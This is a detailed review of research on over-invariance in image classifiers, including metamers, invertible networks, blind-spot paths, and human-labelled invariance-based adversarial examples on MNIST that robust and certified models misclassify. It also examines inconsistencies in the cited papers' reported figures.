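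The metamer also looked like B with real images, from both MNIST and ImageNet, so Jacobsen and colleagues could replace what a photograph showed without changing any of the 1,000 outputs. Some ImageNet metamers had coloured artefacts. The researchers presented the pictures for readers to judge and did not test them on a group of people.

They also trained an invertible network on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. It reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. The network received every coordinate but had learned to ignore information that determined the label.

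To check that invertible networks were not a special case, Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient descent to attack ResNet-152, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They started from one image and changed its pixels for 3,000 steps to reduce the mean squared difference between its logits and those of a second image. The logits ended up approximately matching, but the changed image still looked like the first one.

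The attack doesn't limit the size of the change, so the final image is an invariance-based error compared with A and a sensitivity-based error compared with B. We therefore can't tell from the ResNet-152 attack which fault to correct. If a slight change to B can produce A's logits, a defence against slight changes might also remove such metamers.

### Why cross-entropy leaves information unused

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the loss function, using mutual information. $I(y;z)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $z$ reduces uncertainty about the label $y$. With ten equally common digits, the label carries $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. An invertible network keeps all the label information in the image. One way to count it starts with the logits:

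$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n\,|\,z_s).$$

The bar means "given", so the last term is what the unused variables add for someone who already knows the logits. The count can also start with the unused variables, and the logits then add whatever is missing:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s\,|\,z_n) + I(y;z_n).$$

Cross-entropy training raises $I(y;z_s)$. Once the logits $z_s$ determine the digit $y$, this term is 3.32 bits and the unused variables $z_n$ add no information about $y$, so training can barely reduce the loss further. But $I(y;z_n)$ may also be 3.32 bits, in which case $z_n$ determines the digit too, though the classifier ignores it. An attacker can then change the digit information in $z_n$, which may be what people see, without affecting the output.

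On MNIST, the unused variables $z_n$ also contained the information needed to identify the digit. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a separate classifier on $z_n$ alone, and its test error was 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the network's own logits.

Their remedy, the independence cross-entropy loss, adds a second network called the nuisance classifier, which tries to predict the label from $z_n$. Let $p_y$ be the probability that the main network gives the correct class and $q_y$ the probability that the nuisance classifier gives it. With θ for the main network's weights and φ for the nuisance classifier's, the loss for one image is

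$$\min_\theta \max_\varphi\; \big[-\log p_y(z_s) + \log q_y(z_n)\big].$$

The term $-\log p_y(z_s)$ is ordinary cross-entropy, which trains the logits to predict the label. The term $\log q_y(z_n)$ measures how well the nuisance classifier predicts the label from $z_n$. Training adjusts the nuisance classifier's weights to raise this term and the main network's weights to lower it by removing label information from $z_n$. If the nuisance classifier gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9, the term is −0.11. If $z_n$ contains no information about the label and the ten digits are equally common, the classifier's best prediction is 0.1 for each digit, and the term falls to −2.30.

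In practice they added a third term,

$$-\log\big(p(z_n)\,|\det J|\big),$$

where $p$ is a product of independent normal distributions with learned means and spreads, and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. This term rewards unused variables that look like independent random draws, which stabilises training and helps to separate them from the logits. The determinant corrects for stretching and squeezing, without which the network could score well by squeezing every $z_n$ towards a single likely value.

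Theorem 6 of the paper describes what the loss would achieve if it succeeded completely. Under three assumptions, the theorem compares the training data with a shifted distribution that an adversary has produced.

- Training has removed all label information from the unused variables, so $I_{\text{train}}(y;z_n)=0$.
- The shift doesn't put any back: $I_{\text{shift}}(y;z_n)\le I_{\text{train}}(y;z_n)$.
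- Knowing $z_n$ doesn't make the logits more informative after the shift: $I_{\text{shift}}(y;z_s\,|\,z_n)\le I_{\text{shift}}(y;z_s)$. This excludes cases where the label depends on a combination of the two, such as whether two bits are equal.

The first two assumptions give $I_{\text{shift}}(y;z_n)=0$. By the second equation for $I(y;x)$, all the label information in a shifted image is then $I_{\text{shift}}(y;z_s\,|\,z_n)$, which by the third assumption is at most $I_{\text{shift}}(y;z_s)$. The logits cannot contain more label information than the image they come from, so the two are equal:

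$$I_{\text{shift}}(y;z_s) = I_{\text{shift}}(y;x).$$

The printed theorem has $I_{\text{train}}(y;x)$ on the right-hand side, but the proof gives the version above. The two agree only if the shift does not change the total information the images contain about the label.

The theorem is about information, and informative logits do not guarantee accuracy. If a shift swapped the logits of every 3 with those of a 5, the logits would still identify the digit perfectly, but the classifier would get both wrong. The first assumption also failed in the experiment. After the network was trained with the new loss, a classifier on the unused variables $z_n$ had a test error of 27.7%, far below the 90% of random guessing. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, $z_n$ must still have carried at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the digit.

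Removing even part of the information helped, because metameric sampling on MNIST then changed a digit's style but not its identity. Test error stayed about the same, at 0.38%.

Jacobsen and colleagues also built a dataset, shiftMNIST, to test what happens when a classifier can rely on a shortcut. In the binary version, each training image has one extra pixel on its left border, and the pixel's position gives the class. In the texture version, each class has its own type of background texture. The test images lack the extra pixel in the binary version and have randomly assigned textures in the texture version. All the models had errors below 0.6% while the shortcuts were in place. Without them, the errors were as follows.

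| Model and loss | Code pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The ResNet's error on shuffled textures is close to the 90% expected from guessing, although the digits are still visible. Jacobsen and colleagues report a largest improvement of about 38 percentage points, but they compare the new loss with the ResNet, so this figure includes the effect of changing the architecture. With the architecture held fixed, the new loss reduced the error by 22 points on the binary version and 14 on the textures. Even with the new loss, the model still misclassifies 60% of digits after its shortcut disappears, so it is far from using all the relevant information.

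### Robust features are harder to match

None of these networks had adversarial training, so the results don't show whether such training adds to this invariance or reduces it. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ordinary ResNet-50 networks with ones trained adversarially under an $\ell_2$ budget. They looked at the penultimate layer, whose activations $R(x)$ are the features from which the last layer computes the logits. Starting from a source image $x_1$, they searched for a change that would give it the features of an unrelated target image $x_2$:

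$$\min_\delta\; \|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2.$$

With an ordinary network, the search succeeded, but the result still looked almost exactly like the source. With a robust network, the result looked like the target, even when the target came from a class that was not in the training data.

They then limited how far the source could move. In an ordinary network, a small $\ell_2$ change was enough to bring the source's features close to the target's. In a robust network, the features stayed far apart until the limit was much larger than the training budget, even though adversarial training required stability only within that budget.

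These findings suggest that many metamers of ordinary networks result from excessive sensitivity. If a faint perturbation can give an image of a dog the same features as an image of a boat, the network cannot tell the perturbed dog from the boat. Adversarial training makes features harder to change, which removes the metamers that depend on faint perturbations. The remaining metamers look like neither image, and a search that starts from a real photograph may never reach them.

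### What people see in a metamer

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise and asked people what they saw. They took 400 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories. For each one they changed the noise over 24,000 steps until its activations $A'$ at a chosen layer were close to the photograph's activations $A$, reducing

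$$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|}.$$

They kept a metamer only if the model gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's better than those of a million random pairs of training images matched each other, on three separate measures. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and chose one of the 16 categories.

People recognised metamers from early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. In all ten ordinary models tested first, recognition fell with depth and was near chance, about 6%, at the last layers. Many of these late metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels had the same problem, as did networks trained on stylised images to make them rely less on texture. Late metamers from speech models also sounded like noise, and people could not make out the words in them.

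The definition that Tramèr and colleagues use would not count these metamers as invariance-based adversarial examples, because an image of noise has no valid label. The metamers still show that the model's pre-images contain many images that people would never put in the category.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise in every vision model that Feather and colleagues tested. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Metamers from the late layers of the robust models were still less recognisable than photographs.

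More robust models did not reliably produce metamers that people found easier to recognise. Across 26 vision models, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this came mostly from the gap between models with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant ($P=0.099$). Two modified versions of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of the version with smoother downsampling much more often than those of the version with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex.

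Feather and colleagues explain why a model can have one of the two properties without the other. A robust model gives the original answer to every image that people cannot distinguish from the original. A model passes the metamer test only if people recognise every image that the model cannot distinguish from the original. A constant classifier, which gives every image the same answer, is perfectly robust but fails the metamer test as badly as possible.

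They also tested each model's metamers on the other models. The others generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50 but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. This suggests that ordinary networks have invariances that other networks don't share, and that adversarial training removes some of them.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by matching one image to several networks at once. The procedure took ten optimisation steps on one network, moved to the next, and repeated the cycle. At 80% of the networks' depth, metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable, but metamers matched to a group of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, became recognisable. Metamers from a group of robust transformers,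 which relate patches of the image to one another, looked natural but had low recognition scores. These scores came from other classifiers, not people. This is a reasonable substitute because Feather and colleagues found a strong correlation between human and model recognition, but it is weaker evidence for transformers, which were not the main subject of that comparison.

Every metamer found by gradient descent is approximate, so the result depends on how close a match must be to count as the same. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the same problem for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a code. It measures how far a transformation of the input moves the code, relative to the code's size, and looks for movement below a threshold because exact equality is too brittle a test for continuous values. It also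 points out that a single pair of inputs with equal codes is a collision at one point, which doesn't establish that the model ignores the transformation in general.

### Paths on which the answer never changes

Metamers match a whole layer of activations, but the images in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) only have to keep the model confident in its original answer. The algorithm starts with a source photograph, such as one of a goose, and moves towards a target photograph from another class, such as one of a Scottish terrier.

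1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss for the label "goose" at the current image.
2. Take the difference between the terrier photograph and the current image, and remove the part that lies along $g$. Moving in the remaining direction leaves the confidence unchanged to a first approximation.
3. Move a fraction of the way in that direction.
4. Add a small correction that raises the confidence in "goose".
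5. Repeat until the step limit, or stop if the confidence falls more than a set amount below its starting value.

There is plenty of room for such a path, because keeping one number constant removes only one of the directions in which the image can change. On ResNet-50, the final image looked like the terrier, but the model was still highly confident that it was a goose. The model also stayed highly confident along the straight line from the goose to the final image. With ordinary targeted attacks, which perturbed one photograph until the model gave it another photograph's label, confidence fell to nearly zero along the line between the two images.

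Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated this with about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five targets for each. They compared ordinary versions of ResNet-50 and a transformer called DeiT-S with versions trained adversarially at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. They also measured confidence inside triangles whose corners were the source and two final images. The table includes LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. The last column is the average confidence in the triangles divided by the confidence on the source.

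| Model | LPIPS distance, final image to target | Confidence on source | Average confidence in triangles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

They conclude from the triangles that adversarial training makes under-sensitivity worse. The ResNet-50 figures support this, because the robust model's prediction stays the same over much more of the region. For DeiT-S, however, the average confidence fell and the ratio hardly changed. Differing results from two architectures are not enough to support a general rule.

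The right label for a point inside a triangle is also unclear. A point at the centre is an equal blend of three images, one of a goose and two that look like other things, and nobody asked people to label the blends. High confidence in "goose" is certainly wrong wherever people see a terrier, but elsewhere it may be acceptable, or the image may have no valid label.

The final images are easier to interpret, and on this measure robust training helped. With the ordinary ResNet-50, the largest pixel difference between the final image and the target photograph averaged 0.046, or about 12 steps out of 255. Relative to the target, such an image is an ordinary sensitivity-based example. The robust ResNet-50 required changes of up to 0.746. With the robust DeiT-S, traces of the source were visible in the final images. The final images for both robust models still looked far more like the target than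 the source, so adversarial training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Features can improve while answers get worse

Engstrom and colleagues found less invariance after adversarial training, while the ResNet-50 triangles show more. Both results can be right, because the first holds the network's features constant and the second holds only its final answer constant. Images with the same features must get the same answer, but a network can also give the same answer to images with very different features.

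An example with a single number $x$ as input shows how one kind of invariance can increase while the other decreases. Let the true label be 3 when $x$ is below 1 and 5 when $x$ is above 1.

- The *merging* model computes a feature equal to $x$, except that every $x$ from 0.9 to 1.1 gives the value 1. It answers "3" when the feature is at most 1.
- The *late* model uses $x$ itself as its feature and answers "3" when the feature is at most 1.5.

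The merging model gives 0.95 and 1.05 the same feature, though one is a 3 and the other a 5. It mislabels inputs between 1 and 1.1. The late model gives every input a different feature, so a metamer test on its features would detect no problem. But it mislabels every input between 1 and 1.5, a range five times as wide. Replacing the merging model with the late one removes all the feature-layer invariance but makes the final answer more invariant.

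The invertible network is a real example of the same separation. Its complete output differs for every image, but the network is still over-invariant because the classifier uses only the logits.

Adversarial training could plausibly cause both changes in a network like ResNet-50. It penalises the network when faint perturbations move its features, so matching another image's features comes to require a visible change of content. It also penalises decision boundaries close to training images, which can make the network give the same answer over a larger region. Whether that region contains images with a different true label depends on the perturbation budget and the task. The experiments that measure this directly make bounded changes to images of digits and have people label the results.

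Balasubramanian and colleagues give a more general argument based on the condition number of a matrix, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. If the condition number is 100 and robust training brings the largest singular value down to 1, the smallest is 0.01, and the model barely responds to changes in some direction. This example assumes that the condition number stays at 100, but training that shrank only the largest singular value would lower it.

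Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, examined invariance near the network's output in more detail. They picked one output unit of ResNet-50, such as the one for "cup", and searched for images that kept its activation close to a reference value while differing as much as possible from a reference image. They measured this difference in pixels, in a middle layer or in a deep layer. An image generator trained on natural pictures produced the candidates, and an evolutionary algorithm selected among them. The activations matched only loosely. In one test on a robust network, the unit's activation fell by 34% on average.

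They then showed 25 people images from an ordinary network and an $\ell_2$-robust one, each for 50 milliseconds, and asked them to choose from 12 categories. People recognised the robust network's images more often overall. This advantage was largest when the search had maximised the difference in pixels, and it narrowed when the search had maximised the difference in deeper layers. The robust network's images became harder to recognise with depth, while the ordinary network's were easiest to recognise when the difference was in the deep layer.

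Adversarial training under the $\ell_2$ norm thus improved the network's invariances more at the level of pixels than at the level of objects and poses. Under $\ell_\infty$ training, the images instead stayed recognisable or became more so with depth, though the test used other robust networks to judge this. Tausani and colleagues found that metamers of the same networks followed different trends. They attribute this to the search method, because a metamer stays close to a natural image's activations, while their method moves as far away as the output unit allows.

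All these searches produce artificial images, which might never occur in ordinary use, but a network can also fail to tell ordinary photographs apart. CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and captions in a shared feature space, is the image encoder in many systems that answer questions about pictures. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes a benchmark, MMVP-VLM, made up of pairs of photographs that are close together in CLIP's feature space but far apart in that of DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. The benchmark has 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of visual difference, such as orientation, number and viewpoint. A model gets a pair right only if it matches both photographs to the correct captions.

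In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026), an OpenAI CLIP model got 17 of the 135 pairs right (12.59%). Choosing between the two captions at random for each photograph would give about 25%. The score is low partly because the benchmark's designers chose pairs on which CLIP fails. It therefore confirms that such collisions occur between natural images, but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

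In systems that combine an image encoder with a language model, the encoder's features can also contain information that has no effect on the answer. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives six examples in which Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B all answered a question about an image wrongly with more than 99% confidence. The mistakes included denying the presence of a visible object and misreading colours. The evidence was detectable in the image encoder's output, but removing the relevant part of the image hardly changed the models' answers. A metamer test on the encoder could miss this fault, because the evidence loses its effect later in the system.

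## Perturbed digits that people relabel and robust models do not

To measure over-invariance directly, researchers need images whose true label has changed within the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues made such images from MNIST digits, had people label them, and compared those labels with the predictions of an ordinary classifier and several robust ones. They chose MNIST because it was the only vision dataset on which models could resist large perturbations. Comparing images pixel by pixel also makes some sense for centred digits, but rarely for photographs.

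The attacks alter images without using a classifier. Human labels are expensive, so every model was tested on the same set of altered images. An attack succeeds if people give the altered image a different label from the original, regardless of what the models predict.

### Turning an 8 into a 3 with few pixels

Finding the smallest label-changing perturbation would require the oracle's label for every nearby image. The $\ell_0$ attack approximates this perturbation by copying strokes from training images of other digits.

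1. Take the training images of every other digit, leaving out the 20% that are least typical.
2. Make many altered copies of each one, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, shears of up to 20% and changes of size of up to 50%. Changes this small should not alter which digit people see.
3. Pick the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Suppose it is a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5 and ignore the fainter differences.
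5. Divide the marked pixels into clusters with spectral clustering, an algorithm that groups points by how closely they are connected.
6. Apply every possible subset of the clusters to the 8. Three clusters give $2^3 = 8$ candidates.
7. Score the candidates with a generative network trained to produce digits of a requested class. The score estimates how plausible an image is as a member of a class, which saves having a person inspect every candidate.

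In Tramèr and colleagues' example, one of the three clusters is enough to turn the 8 into a 3. Adding another just puts extra pixels at the bottom of the 3. Removing unneeded clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful examples changed 25.9 pixels on average, about 3% of the image. Each gives an upper bound on the label-changing distance $\varepsilon^*$ of its starting digit, since a smaller edit might also have worked.

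### Fading one digit into another

The $\ell_\infty$ attack is simpler, because every pixel has its own allowance and leaving a pixel alone saves nothing. It uses the same altered training images but considers only certain target digits, which Tramèr and colleagues found more convincing. For a 1, the target is always a 7 or a 4. Each pixel $x_i$ then moves towards its value $t_i$ in the target image as far as the budget allows:

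$$x^*_i = x_i + \max\big(-\varepsilon,\ \min(\varepsilon,\ t_i - x_i)\big).$$

With a perturbation budget of 0.4, a black pixel rises from 0 to 0.4 where the target digit has a stroke, and a white pixel falls from 1 to 0.6 where the target has none. The result is a blend of the two digits in which the strokes that should disappear are still brighter than the new ones. With a budget of 0.3, the difference is larger, because the strokes that should disappear only fall to 0.7 and the new ones only reach 0.3.

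One of the researchers also edited 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget, until they judged that the class had changed. A person can use the budget in ways that the formula can't. For example, at a budget of 0.4, they could lower an unwanted stroke to 0.6 and raise the background beside it to 0.4, leaving a contrast of only 0.2, while the wanted strokes stay fully white. At a budget of 0.3, the contrast cannot go below 0.4. This may be why editing by hand helped so much more at the larger budget.

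### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified MNIST digits and half drawn at random from the altered images. For 98 of 100 unmodified digits, everyone who saw the digit gave it the same label, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. People relabelled the altered images at the following rates.

| Images | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| Unmodified digits | 0% |
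| $\ell_0$ attack | 55% |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack, budget 0.3 | 21% |
| $\ell_\infty$ by hand, budget 0.3 | 26% |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack, budget 0.4 | 37% |
| $\ell_\infty$ by hand, budget 0.4 | 88% |

These rates are lower bounds on how many digits can be changed into a different digit within the budget, since a failed attempt doesn't prove that the change is impossible. At 0.4, the automated attack missed most of these digits. At 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, a person did only slightly better than the algorithm. The results show that a budget of 0.4 is too large for most digits and that 0.3 is too large for a substantial minority, but not whether 0.3 is safe for the rest.

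The counts behind the $\ell_0$ figure add up to 107 for a set of 100 images. Tramèr and colleagues report that at least 70% of evaluators agreed on a new label for 55 images, that at least 70% kept the original label for 34, and that there was no consensus on 18. The 2019 workshop paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, which describes an earlier version of the study, gives 48, 34 and 18, which sum to 100, but it also reports a success rate of 55%. For the $\ell_\infty$ attack at 0.3, the workshop paper's text gives 14 relabelled images under the 70% rule, while its table gives 21%.

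The papers probably mix two rules. Before testing any model, both papers sort the images by plurality, the most common human answer. The figures of 55 and 21 are probably plurality counts. One model result supports this. The workshop paper reports that one classifier labelled exactly one of the successful $\ell_\infty$ examples correctly and scored 5%, which matches one in 21, whereas one in 14 would be 7%.

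Under the stricter rule, the success rates were 48% for the $\ell_0$ attack and 14% for the $\ell_\infty$ attack at 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues say that the 88% for hand-made examples also follows the 70% rule, but they say the same of the 55% figure. In any case, each image received few judgements. Forty people each labelled 50 altered images, which gives 2,000 judgements, or about five per image if the study spread them evenly over some 400 images. With five judgements, a 70% consensus requires four people to agree.

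None of this changes the main finding that people often see a new digit within the perturbation budgets researchers had been using to train and certify models. Even if the true rate for the hand-made examples were well below 88%, it would be far from zero.

### How often the models agree with people

Tramèr and colleagues tested six classifiers on the images that people had relabelled. The undefended one was a ResNet-18. Two were adversarially trained with PGD, one with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 and one with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2. "$\ell_0$ Sparse" uses a sparse Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels.

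The remaining two models come from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018). The Analysis by Synthesis model, or ABS, has a separate generative network for each of the ten digits. Given an image, it searches each network for the version of that digit that best reproduces the image, then outputs the digit whose network gives the image the highest estimated likelihood. Binary-ABS does the same after setting every pixel below 0.5 to black and every other pixel to white.

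In the table, "agrees" is the share of relabelled images on which the model predicts the new human label. "Robust" is the usual robust accuracy, measured for $\ell_0$ with an attack that could change 25 pixels.

| Model | $\ell_0$: agrees | $\ell_0$: robust | $\ell_\infty$ 0.3: agrees | $\ell_\infty$ 0.3: robust | $\ell_\infty$ 0.4: agrees | $\ell_\infty$ 0.4: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
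| Undefended | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| $\ell_0$ Sparse | 38% | 45% | 19% | 8% | 27% | 0% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 63% | 0% | 77% | 8% | 60% |
| ABS | 58% | 43% | 14% | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ PGD | 56% | 0% | 0% | 92% | 16% | 7% |
| $\ell_2$ PGD | 27% | 40% | 5% | 1% | 19% | 0% |

On unmodified digits, all six models agreed with people 99% of the time. On the relabelled images, the undefended model agreed with people most often in all three tests. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the two models with high robust accuracy, Binary-ABS and $\ell_\infty$ PGD, agreed with people on none of the images. Some of the other pairings test a defence on changes it was not built to handle. Training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 is not meant to keep a model stable when 25 pixels can change freely, so Tramèr and colleagues do not count the 56% figure as a successful attack on that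 model.

Binary-ABS is the clearest example of how robustness can produce these errors. It thresholds each pixel to black or white, so a black pixel raised to 0.4 stays black and a white pixel lowered to 0.6 stays white. Only pixels that start grey can cross the threshold, and MNIST has few of them. The model therefore receives almost the same input before and after the attack, however different the two images look to a person. Jacobsen and colleagues had already shown a 1 and a 4 that become identical when every pixel is rounded to black or white.

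The undefended model was wrong on two-thirds of the relabelled images at a budget of 0.3, so robust training cannot be the only source of these errors. It may remove most of the correct answers that an ordinary model would have given. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a larger perturbation is more likely to change a model's answer, so a smaller one that still alters the human label is the harder test. The undefended model's higher score at 0.4 therefore does not mean that the larger budget is less dangerous.

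### How much the comparison can bear

The percentages for the $\ell_\infty$ attack at 0.3 rest on 21 images, so each image counts for nearly five percentage points. The undefended model's 33% is seven images, and the other models score between zero and four. The difference between seven and zero is unlikely to be luck, since two equally good models would split seven to zero, in either direction, only about 1.6% of the time. The difference between seven and four, for $\ell_0$ Sparse, could easily be luck. The $\ell_0$ results rest on 55 images and those for $\ell_\infty$ at 0.4 on 37.

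A larger problem is that the undefended baseline's scores changed between the two papers. In 2019 it agreed with people on 54% of the $\ell_0$ examples, slightly less than ABS (58%) and $\ell_\infty$ PGD (56%). In 2020 it scored 80%, while the figures for all five robust models stayed the same. On the $\ell_\infty$ examples at 0.3, the baseline rose from 0% to 33%. ABS also rose from 0% to 14% and $\ell_0$ Sparse from 0% to 19%, which a new baseline cannot explain. The 2020 paper doesn't mention any of these changes.

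Compared with the undefended 2019 baseline, three of the five robust models did worse on the $\ell_0$ examples and two did better, while on the $\ell_\infty$ examples all the models performed almost the same. So the robust models all do worse than one undefended ResNet-18, but not worse than undefended models in general. The networks differ in both architecture and training, so either could cause a gap between any two of them.

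The ranking of the robust models is also weaker evidence than it seems. As Tramèr and colleagues write, the models with the highest $\ell_0$ robustness in general agree with people least. But Binary-ABS, which has the highest robust accuracy (63%), agrees with people more often than $\ell_0$ Sparse and $\ell_2$ PGD do.

The $\ell_0$ robust accuracies are probably also too high. They come from the Pointwise Attack of Schott and colleagues, which adds black and white specks until the model misclassifies the image, then restores pixels one at a time for as long as the error persists. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) compares it with a stronger attack, a version of PGD limited to a fixed number of pixels. When the attacks could change 15 pixels, an $\ell_2$-trained MNIST model had 73.0% robust accuracy under the Pointwise Attack and 34.0% under the stronger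 one. The 40% that Tramèr and colleagues report for their own $\ell_2$-trained model at 25 pixels is therefore an upper bound.

### Raising the training budget

A cleaner test holds the architecture fixed and varies only the budget used in training. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of identical networks with PGD, using $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0 to 0.4. They trained a second series with $\ell_1$ budgets from 0 to 15, because $\ell_1$ training is a practical substitute for $\ell_0$ training. They tested each series on the matching set of relabelled images.

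In both series, the networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often. This is the paper's best evidence that robust training itself increases the error, because it does not depend on using a ResNet-18 as the baseline or on comparing different kinds of defence. But it comes from the same small sets of images, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

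The effect also extends beyond the training budget. The usual robust accuracy of the $\ell_\infty$ series drops sharply once the attack exceeds that budget.

| Training budget | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 0.3 | 0% | 6% | 92% | 93% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 90% |

The network trained with a budget of 0.2 has almost no robustness to perturbations of 0.3. Yet it was more likely than the undefended network to keep the old label on images that people relabelled, made with budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues report the same for training budgets below 0.1.

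The two results are compatible because they concern different directions. Robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation an attacker can find, whereas the relabelled images all lie in directions that lead towards another digit. Training at 0.2 may push the decision boundary far away in those directions but leave it close in some others. If so, training with a budget too small to change any label can still make a model over-invariant to larger perturbations. This doesn't follow from the definitions, so it has to be measured for each training method.

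Adding small rotations and shifts during training improved the models' agreement with people, but at large perturbation budgets they still did worse than an undefended model.

### A correct proof and a wrong answer

The most striking result concerns a model with a proof of robustness, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). Their method, CROWN-IBP, builds on interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of possible values through the network instead of a single value.

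With a budget of 0.4, for instance, a white pixel can lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1 and a black one from 0 to 0.4. If a unit in the first layer subtracts the black pixel from the white one, its output lies between 0.2 and 1. Each later layer computes its ranges from those of the layer before it, up to the logits. The last step gives a lower bound on the margin between the correct logit and each of the others. If all these bounds are above zero, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction.

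The ranges are wider than necessary because the calculation ignores that units in one layer depend on the same pixels. During training, Zhang and colleagues therefore combine these ranges with a tighter bound, which replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Training then reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD gives only a lower bound.

At a budget of 0.4 on MNIST, their best model had a verified error of 12.06%, compared with 15.01% for the best earlier method. It misclassified 2.17% of unmodified digits, and a 200-step PGD attack raised the error to 9.47%, so its robust error is between 9.47% and 12.06%. The method proves that for about 87.9% of test digits, the model returns the original label for every image within 0.4 of the digit. Tramèr and colleagues round this down to 87%.

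They ran the model on all 100 of their automated examples at 0.4, including those that people had not relabelled. It returned the original MNIST label for 96 of them, about what one would expect from the certificate. It agreed with the human labels on 63% according to the section that reports the experiment, but 60% according to the introduction. The paper does not explain the difference. On the 50 hand-made examples, the model agreed with people on 12%.

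The scores of 63% and 12% give little information about this particular model, because any model that kept the original label on every image would have scored the same. People relabelled 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, which left 63% and 12% with their original labels. Tramèr and colleagues call the 12% no better than chance, which is numerically fair for ten classes, but the model consistently returns the original digit's label rather than guessing.

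If the model matched the original label on 96 of the 100 images and the human label on 63, it agreed with people on at most two of the 37 relabelled images. The undefended ResNet-18 agreed with them on 19.

The proof was still correct, since it covers only the stability of the model's answer, which hardly ever changed in the experiment. For most digits, though, a perturbation of up to 0.4 can change the true label, which the proof does not cover.

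For those digits, a certificate guarantees an error on the altered image. About 88% of test images have a certificate, and if the 50 edited digits are typical, about 88% also have a different digit within range. At least 76% must then have both, so the model is guaranteed to misclassify an altered version of roughly three-quarters of the test digits. With only 50 edited digits the estimate is rough, but even if the true relabelling rate were 76%, near the lower end of the plausible range for that sample, the overlap would still be at least 64%. By this measure, reducing the verified error from 15.01% to 12.06% may have made the model worse, because each newly certified digit with a different digit within range adds a guaranteed error.

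If an image is ambiguous, its original label may be as good as any other. This may be true of some automated $\ell_\infty$ examples, which blend two digits. The hand-made examples are less ambiguous if at least 70% of evaluators did agree on the same new label for 88% of them.

### Later tests

Tramèr and colleagues published their examples, so others could test new models on them. The closest replication is by Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, first in the ordinary way and then with PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, and tested both versions on 100 of the hand-made images.

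| Model | Unmodified digits | Under PGD at 0.3 | Agreement on hand-made images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial training | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |

Both networks have the same architecture, so the 22-point drop avoids the main weakness of the 2020 comparison. A loss of about four points in accuracy on unmodified digits could explain a small part of the drop. The score of 57.9% doesn't correspond to a whole number of images out of 100, and Rauter and colleagues don't explain why. Their scores also aren't comparable with the 2020 table, because they count every image in the set, whether or not people relabelled it. The result is new evidence about models but not about images, because one research group made all the test examples.

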